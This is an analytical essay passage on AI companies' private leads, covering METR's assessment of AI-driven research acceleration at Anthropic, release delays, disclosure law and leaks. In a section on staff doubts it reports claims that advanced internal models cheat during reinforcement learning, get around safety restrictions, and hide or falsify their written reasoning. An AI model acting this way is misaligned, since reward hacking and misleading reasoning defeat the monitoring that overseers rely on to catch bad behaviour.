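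Nearly all the evidence comes from released models and from work outside the leading AI companies. The company in He and colleagues' study, for example, sells customer-support software, and its engineers don't decide which large training runs are worth the money. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview are a partial exception because its staff had that model before outsiders did, but the tests used a standard coding exercise rather than the company's own research.

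The tests are also short compared with a private lead of several months or more. Tasks in METR's first trial took an average of two hours, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents had six days. Tests this short could miss gains that come with practice. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and about twice as many after nine months, though newer models and other changes at the company may account for part of that growth.

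A direct test would give an unreleased model to half of a company's research teams, chosen at random, and the best public model to the other half, then compare their progress over several months. Only an AI company could run this test, and it would have to slow half of its own research.

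## Measurements inside AI companies: what unreleased models have done for their owners

Anthropic's internal records are less conclusive than such a trial would be, but they cover the right models and the right kind of work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied those records and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

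Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also judged that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact the public version of the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

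### What METR could see

METR's list of the data, reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, merged code, spending on AI agents and surveys of employees. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a few requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out. The estimates therefore depend on Anthropic's own measurements. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

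The data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates when their training ended as July, August–September and September–October 2026. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

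These three models are unlikely to be the cause of the acceleration, though The Indian Express presents them that way. The faster progress began around October 2025, so a model that finished training in July 2026 could have helped only with the last few months. For most of that year, Anthropic's researchers must have been using earlier models, many of which customers could eventually use too.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

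METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated both released and unreleased models by the day they became available to most employees. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) reworked METR's graph in a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and put the newer trend at about 29 points a year, so the older one must have been about 15.

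The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

The figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the system card (technical documentation) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

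| Analysis | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the new slope starting ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

The last two rows concern another reading of the graph. thezvi notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That would mean Anthropic had built one unusually good model, not that its research had become faster. The newer internal models make this less plausible because they continue the steeper trend. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope also fits quite well, in which case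 the lasting acceleration is about 1.6 or 1.7.

So people who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's pace had not changed. This makes it harder to forecast private leads from public products, because the unreleased models provide the best evidence for distinguishing the two explanations.

METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

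### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. On that estimate, if the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

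Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. According to Rodriguez's summary of one public part, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. They voted by emoji in informal Slack polls, and their average estimate was that the company's best internal model raised their productivity roughly twelvefold compared with working without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity differs from the speed of a whole company.

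METR had already criticised how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, which is another reason not to take the twelvefold figure literally.

Even people who can see all the data disagree about what caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Dprkay counts two of the 11 researchers quoted in the public version as mentioning hiring, and a third researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

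METR found that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits METR's main finding, and Anthropic seems to have gained speed without replacing its researchers.

Records of merged code are less subjective than polls. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with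 his conclusion.

### Two other explanations

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a forum thread that began in 2024), proposed that Anthropic's acceleration might be a delayed version of something that had already happened at OpenAI. In mid-to-late 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers) to work through problems step by step. The rate at which OpenAI's models improved roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI agents had caused the second doubling on top of the first, one might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company had one doubling.

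The first half of this explanation has independent support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when agents were too weak to do much of the work. This weakens the argument that only AI assistance could have kept Anthropic's progress fast for a year.

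But both explanations could be partly true. Reasoning training could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going as the early gains ran out. METR's statement that other causes mattered more at the start is consistent with this. To decide between them, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's researchers changed and when, and much of that is redacted.

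Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but questions the 80%. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more computing. This is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

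(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast, or twice as fast if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is counted separately. If overall progress had doubled, AI alone would have sped it up by a factor below 1.5 instead of about 1.8.

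The same equation gives a rough check on the staff polls. Without extra computing, research labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. A real twelvefold increase in productivity would make progress almost four times as fast, which is well above METR's central estimate and outside the range it considered unsurprising. Unless the equation is badly wrong, employees overestimated how much AI helped, or AI helped with only part of their work.

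Whether to credit AI or computing depends partly on the question being asked. If Anthropic bought the extra computers only because its models had made researchers faster, then without the models it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra computers. But the distinction matters for a private lead, because a rival that obtains an equally good model will not reach the same speed without enough computers to test the model's suggestions.

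### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

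METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded, as KSL reports, that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

The threshold has two parts, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

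In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has.

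These statements are less contradictory than they look. METR's estimates imply that overall progress doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase, so AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic could accept all of METR's numbers and still deny that AI alone had doubled its pace. The threshold's wording is less strict, because it requires only that AI is a plausible cause. The result also depends on the baseline, since doubling the pace of an unusually slow period is easier than doubling the fastest sustained rate.

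The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little for the size of a private lead, but it determines what outsiders hear. A company can describe 1.97 as "not yet" a doubling or as "about" a doubling, and in August the public got only the first description. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a 5 November statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its speed and its position on the threshold "in the coming weeks".

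Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Thezvi quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automating it by the end of that year. But the index doesn't measure how fast the research goes, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. By the earlier formula for partial speed-ups, research would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, unless AI also sped up some of the rest. Most of the acceleration METR estimated must therefore have come from assistance with work that people still led, or from something other than AI.

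### Google and OpenAI

Google had already used AI to improve its own computing systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically and develops the most successful ones further. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, one of these programs had been scheduling work in the company's data centres for over a year. Google reported that this program recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%.

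The figures for these savings are more reliable than staff polls because a company can measure its computer use directly. The savings are worth a lot to a company of Google's size, but they speed up AI development very little. Making one piece of code 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, because that code took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve is an early example of compounding in the strict sense, because Gemini models helped to train later Gemini models. Its private use also lasted more than a year, and outsiders did not need to know about it, much like a process used inside a dye factory.

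OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

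An agent-workday measures how long agents worked, and an agent may spend the day on something that a person would have done in an hour or not done at all. Liberty therefore warns against concluding that research goes 3.1 times as fast. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress, but more experiments help only if they are worth running. Use also varies widely between researchers. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's published graph that a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 a day, roughly 12 times the median. If the heaviest users gain the most, the averages could combine large speed-ups for some teams with small ones for others.

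OpenAI also says its models helped design its Jalapeño chip, including the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, later used the GPT-6 Astra model to write programs for the chip. On the parts of an AI model that OpenAI chose to report, these programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. As with AlphaEvolve, the speedup for the whole model is smaller.

None of these figures separates the period when OpenAI had a model to itself from the period after release, but a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, does. On 5 September 2026, as Astra was becoming available to customers, he wrote that it "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that, because productivity had risen so much, OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months and would ship them at its developer conference instead of in the middle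 of the following year.

This is unusually explicit support for the claim that private use is valuable. But Sottiaux was talking about only some of OpenAI's product plans, and a team can finish an app six months early without bringing the next AI model six months closer. He also had an interest in impressing customers who were about to get access to Astra. His claim covers only OpenAI's own schedule, not how far behind rivals were or what they could do with their own models.

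Three days later, OpenAI said that a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved a famous mathematical problem with about 10,000 agents working at once. Other people disputed how OpenAI had reached the result and who deserved credit. But if OpenAI described the model accurately, the company had a new private lead over its customers almost as soon as it gave up the old one. Liberty suggests that a company might keep renewing its lead this way if each private model helps build the next before competitors catch up with the last.

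### The gain over the best model a rival can use

METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past. For a private lead, as with the experiments, the relevant comparison is with a rival that also uses AI, because AI could double the speed of research everywhere without giving any company a bigger capability gap than it would otherwise have had.

Suppose that AI speeds up the leader's work by a factor of 1.8, in line with METR's estimates, and that the two companies would work at the same speed without AI. After six months, the capability gap, measured in months of progress at that shared speed, will have grown by six times the difference between their acceleration factors.

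| Rival's acceleration factor | Growth of the gap in six months |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no AI) | 4.8 months |
| 1.4 | 2.4 months |
| 1.6 | 1.2 months |
| 1.8 (an equally useful model) | None |

The first row is unrealistic, because even companies far behind can buy access to a good model. Liberty mentions a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. The last row may be closest to the truth for the leading companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a few months later. The estimate comes from an outsider and covers engineering, not research as a whole. But if it is roughly right, two companies with separate private models were gaining about equally from AI, so AI was not widening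 either company's lead over the other.

By the same estimate, a company with the later tools would have worked about 14% faster than one still using the tools from a few months earlier. Even this figure probably overstates the model's contribution, since part of the improvement came from better software around it and from people learning how to use it.

The Slack polls suggest a larger difference. The productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with their newest internal model was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Tadepalli's equation, doubling research labour with no extra computing makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Because the polls are such weak evidence, this is better treated as a high estimate than as a second measurement. Together, the two calculations suggest a leader might work 14% to 50% faster than a rival whose model is a few months older.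 If the leader's acceleration factor is 1.8, the capability gap would grow by one to four months over half a year.

What the leader withholds partly determines how much older a rival's model has to be. On METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as models that Anthropic released. Dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. If Dprkay is right, Anthropic gained little in these two cases by withholding the stronger version.

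However, the dates on the graph show when employees got each model, and customers got the released versions later. At 29 points a year, a two-month wait before release would add almost five points to the gap between what employees and customers could use. A delay can therefore add more to the gap than a stronger private version does. Model 4 also scored particularly well and had no public counterpart with the same date, so its lead over public models may be much longer than three weeks.

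These estimates apply to the acceleration of 2026. If AI comes to do most of the research, even a few weeks' difference between models could have a much larger effect, as in the forecasts for outside safety researchers. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Cotra's extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes no such bottleneck.

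Two companies with the same model may still work at different speeds. Liberty argues that a company very used to working with agents could get more from a slightly weaker model than a slower organisation gets from a stronger one. If so, the advantage could outlast the private period, because releasing a model does not give rivals the habits and internal software that its owner developed around it. Some of the benefit that Sottiaux attributed to Astra would also have come from OpenAI's experience with agents.

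The history of the capability index gives some direct evidence that a faster company does not always stay in front. When OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, its models took the lead for a while. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and it then took over the lead, according to nostalgebraist. If reasoning training was the cause, OpenAI's advantage was a method that competitors could learn, which is how many industrial leads have ended. A private model that speeds up research is a different kind of advantage, but Anthropic's competitors can build their own, and OpenAI already has.

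## Interviews and company conduct: will the best models stay private?

A private lead in AI lasts only until rivals have something as good, and they can buy access to the leading model if its owner sells it. The owner therefore partly decides how long the lead lasts. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what companies would do with models that could contribute meaningfully to AI research.

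They had invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Of those, seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or another participant's recommendation. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. People who already think a lot about self-improving AI were probably more likely to accept, so the group's arguments are more informative than its percentages.

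Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about release, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six had mixed views. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to "increasingly" reserve such systems for internal use. People with mixed views could agree with that weaker statement, but adding all six to the ten gives only 16, so the wording doesn't explain the whole difference. Field and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers into categories, which leaves some room for error. The safer figure is ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

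### Reasons to withhold and reasons to sell

Participants gave these reasons, with the number of interviews in which each came up:

| Reasons to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Scarce computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Fear of copying or misuse | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
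| | | Customers' specialist knowledge | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, so the columns are not votes.

Companies might keep their best models private because computing power is scarce, and a chip serving customers is unavailable for research. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, selling would be as attractive as internal use only if customers paid ten times the cost of the computing. But the rate probably falls as internal use grows, because researchers can supervise only so many agents and companies run the best experiments first. A company would then use chips internally until the next one was worth no more to its research than customers would pay for it, and sell the use of the rest. Scarcity alone therefore suggests that companies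 will divide their computing between research and customers rather than stop selling.

A doctoral student expected companies to keep a large model private and sell cheaper models trained with it, which would earn revenue and make the large model harder to copy. A researcher at a leading company thought selling would still be attractive because AI companies know much less than their customers about every field except AI.

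A startup founder thought people overestimated the chances of secrecy, since AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see growing revenue. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). At $20 billion a year, that would last about four years without new investment. But a listed company has to report its revenue to shareholders, who may object if it withholds its best product.

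Field and colleagues list government intervention among the reasons for release, and one participant thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself. But a government can demand tests or access for its own agencies without making the company sell to anyone. The state would then know about the model, but the company would keep its lead over competitors.

### How long companies have waited

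Companies' conduct is a better guide than expectations, but the available dates mark different events, which can be months apart. A date may mark when a model finished training, when employees started using it, when the company announced it, or when some or all customers got access.

| Model | Start of the known private period | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safety work and revision before release | Release, March 2023 | Six months |
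| o1 | Unclear | Preview release, September 2024 | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | System card, 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Release from early September 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Announcement, 8 September 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November | At least 14 weeks |
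| Anthropic's Model 3 | End of training, August–September 2026 | Release of a variant, 9 November | 6 to 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | End of training, September–October 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November | Up to 9 weeks by then |

The GPT-4 figure comes from OpenAI, which reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before release. The Mythos Preview date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which called it the company's most capable model to date. Employees had used both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before then. Thibault Sottiaux remarked that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before release, which suggests that the private period mattered but doesn't show how long it lasted.

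The dates for Anthropic's numbered models come from The Indian Express's report on METR's assessment. All three models were unreleased when METR published the assessment on 5 November. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies this model as a variant of Model 3 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. If he is right, customers got a version of Model 3 six to 14 weeks after its training ended. Model 2 may be less of an exception than it looks, because dprkay infers that a slightly weaker version of it was already on sale.

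By the time customers got Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had finished training Model 4. If a company keeps each model private for longer than it takes to produce the next, its staff will always have a better model than its customers. Suppose a company finishes a better model every six weeks and releases each one ten weeks later. It then always has one or two unreleased models, although it eventually sells all of them. Anthropic's dates are roughly consistent with this pattern, since it finished training three models within about four months.

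A permanent private lead therefore doesn't require a company to withhold any model permanently. In this example, customers are always ten weeks behind.

METR also listed an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so keeping a model internal is not new. But that model would have been much less useful to its owner than a current one.

### Shorter waits and narrower releases

Only two rows in the table cover a finished period of known length. They suggest that waits have shortened, from six months for GPT-4 to at most 14 weeks for Model 3. The comparison is weak because the periods start from different events at different companies. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also upgrades to existing models, while GPT-4 was a new generation and may have needed more testing.

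Competition gives companies a strong reason to release their best models quickly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about ten weeks after customers began to get GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. A company that withheld its best model that month would have had to offer customers an older one while its rivals sold new ones.

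But a release in 2026 did not always give outsiders what employees had. Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model (Anthropic, 2026), and the 5.2 versions are arranged the same way. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has weaker safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

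These safeguards probably do little to protect Anthropic's lead, since a rival does not need help with viruses to build a better AI model. Limits on AI research, like the one that kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Fable 5, matter much more. A company can sell a model with such a limit indefinitely and still keep much of the research advantage to itself.

A company can also benefit from a model before releasing it to customers. During testing, for example, the 5.2 model helped Anthropic's engineers move software to new systems in projects that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible. It also produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

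Companies may keep some advantage after they release a model because they can run it with more computing than their customers can. A customer with the same model and a small budget cannot run thousands of agents on one problem. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than outsiders do, though this number is a rough guess.

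### Staff who doubt that release is safe

In the 2025 interviews, fear of copying or misuse came up half as often as competitive advantage. By late 2026, safety had become a much more prominent reason to withhold a model. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, *AI employees sound alarm*, 24 November 2026). The sources described these models as far more powerful than anything either company had released.

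Researchers gave two main reasons. First, more capable models find better ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including getting around safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, some of the most advanced internal models now hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Two of Field and colleagues' participants had said that a decision to do this for a research advantage would be an important milestone on the way to automated AI research. Mills reports that employees debated the idea, but doesn't report that a company decided to adopt it.

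OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for its own use of models. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

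The sources are anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a small or large share of either company. Worried staff also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies do not contradict the central claim, and both companies accept that safety can delay a model. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, which would lead them to release models sooner.

Safety concerns can lengthen the time a company keeps a model private while reducing what it gains from each month. A company that withholds a model only to stop competitors using it can let its own researchers use it freely, but if nobody can reliably control the model, the company has good reason to limit internal use too. Multiplying a long safety delay by the monthly gain from unrestricted use would therefore overstate the value of the lead.

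### Publishing the results and keeping the model

Tartaglia refused to show Cardano a single solved cubic equation because it would have revealed the rule. OpenAI could publish hundreds of solved problems without that risk. On 6 October 2026, it released 722 manuscripts by a private model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. Readers can check the theorems and may learn new techniques from them, but cannot use them to reconstruct the model's weights or training recipe.

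This reverses the old arrangement in science, in which a discoverer could not both get credit for a result and keep it private. An AI company can publish theorems for credit and keep using the model that found them. In David's terms, it gets the Republic of Science's reward for the results and the Realm of Technology's reward for the model. Mills reports that some people want to extend the idea by having companies offer products in science and business while keeping their most advanced models in-house.

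How impressive the manuscripts are depends on how many are correct. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many people consider the Navier–Stokes result credible but that it has no formal recognition yet.

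Anthropic's case began on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, posted a four-page note claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The note did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but Mills identifies it as an unreleased "research" version. Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof.

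Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he did not publish a written version because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long. He admitted he did not yet understand all of it, and that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Mathematicians still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no unfinished steps or extra assumptions. By 20 November, an independent project had confirmed that its copy matched Alpöge's files, but its full computer check was still running. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that a proof that passes the computer check would very probably satisfy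 him too, though he did not yet understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

Even a confirmed proof would not establish what the model can do by itself. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with crucial later steps. Outsiders can check the finished proof, but they can't learn from it how many attempts failed or how much computing the work took, and both affect how useful the model would be in AI research.

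Alpöge had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the proof late the previous Sunday. He wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", and the announcement came the day after the company's stock market debut. The theorem stayed private for about five days after he reported it, while the model that helped find it remained unreleased.

### What companies have to disclose

A company that publishes nothing about an internal model may still have to tell a government about it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

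The public does not automatically see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Developers must publish a separate report when they make a new model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not trigger one. Developers can also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, but developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both laws require developers to assess whether internal use could cause a catastrophe. Because neither law is about competition, developers don't have to state how much faster their research has become or how far ahead they are.

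The reach of the European Union's AI Act is less clear. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, a model used for "purely internal processes" may fall outside these duties if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this describes a model that only its researchers use. The opposing argument is that a model used to build the company's next product is essential to that product. If regulators accept that argument, the Act could cover much of the private use that matters for a lead. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duties for its best model by not selling it.

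A company can voluntarily disclose more than the law requires and still leave out the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including its tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for acceleration. METR saw much more for its later assessment, but its staff interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

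Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended that assessment's redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Safety and commercial interest both favour these redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. Competitors can learn from the public version that Anthropic has stronger models and roughly how fast it is progressing, but they still have to work out its methods themselves.

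## Evidence on leaks: staff, theft, copying and independent rediscovery

A company decides when to release its model to customers but has less control over what competitors learn before then. Employees change jobs, thieves copy files, and other researchers may have the same idea. How much a rival gains depends on what it obtains.

### Four things that can escape

A rival may learn only that something is possible, or it may also get secret methods, the weights, or enough of the model's outputs for distillation.

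| What escapes | Who can carry it | What a rival still needs | Does private use stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something is possible | Staff, investors, reporters, the company itself | A method, data and computers | Only if everyone keeps quiet |
| Method secrets | Departing staff, thieves who copy documents or code | Data, computers and engineers who can adapt the method | No |
| Weights | Thieves, employees, outside testers | Computers to run the model, and a method for building the next one | Partly, because fewer people can reach a copy |
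| Outputs good enough for distillation | Customers, and anyone who buys transcripts | A fairly good model of its own, and computers to train it | Mostly |

Knowledge that something is possible is the hardest of these to contain, because a company often wants to spread it. When OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, it showed competitors what a private model could do but did not explain how to build one. Such knowledge can also leak early. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on better reasoning under the code name Strawberry, two months before customers could try o1. Competitors could not have built o1 from that report, but it gave them a reason to look for a method, as Fior's boast had done for Tartaglia.

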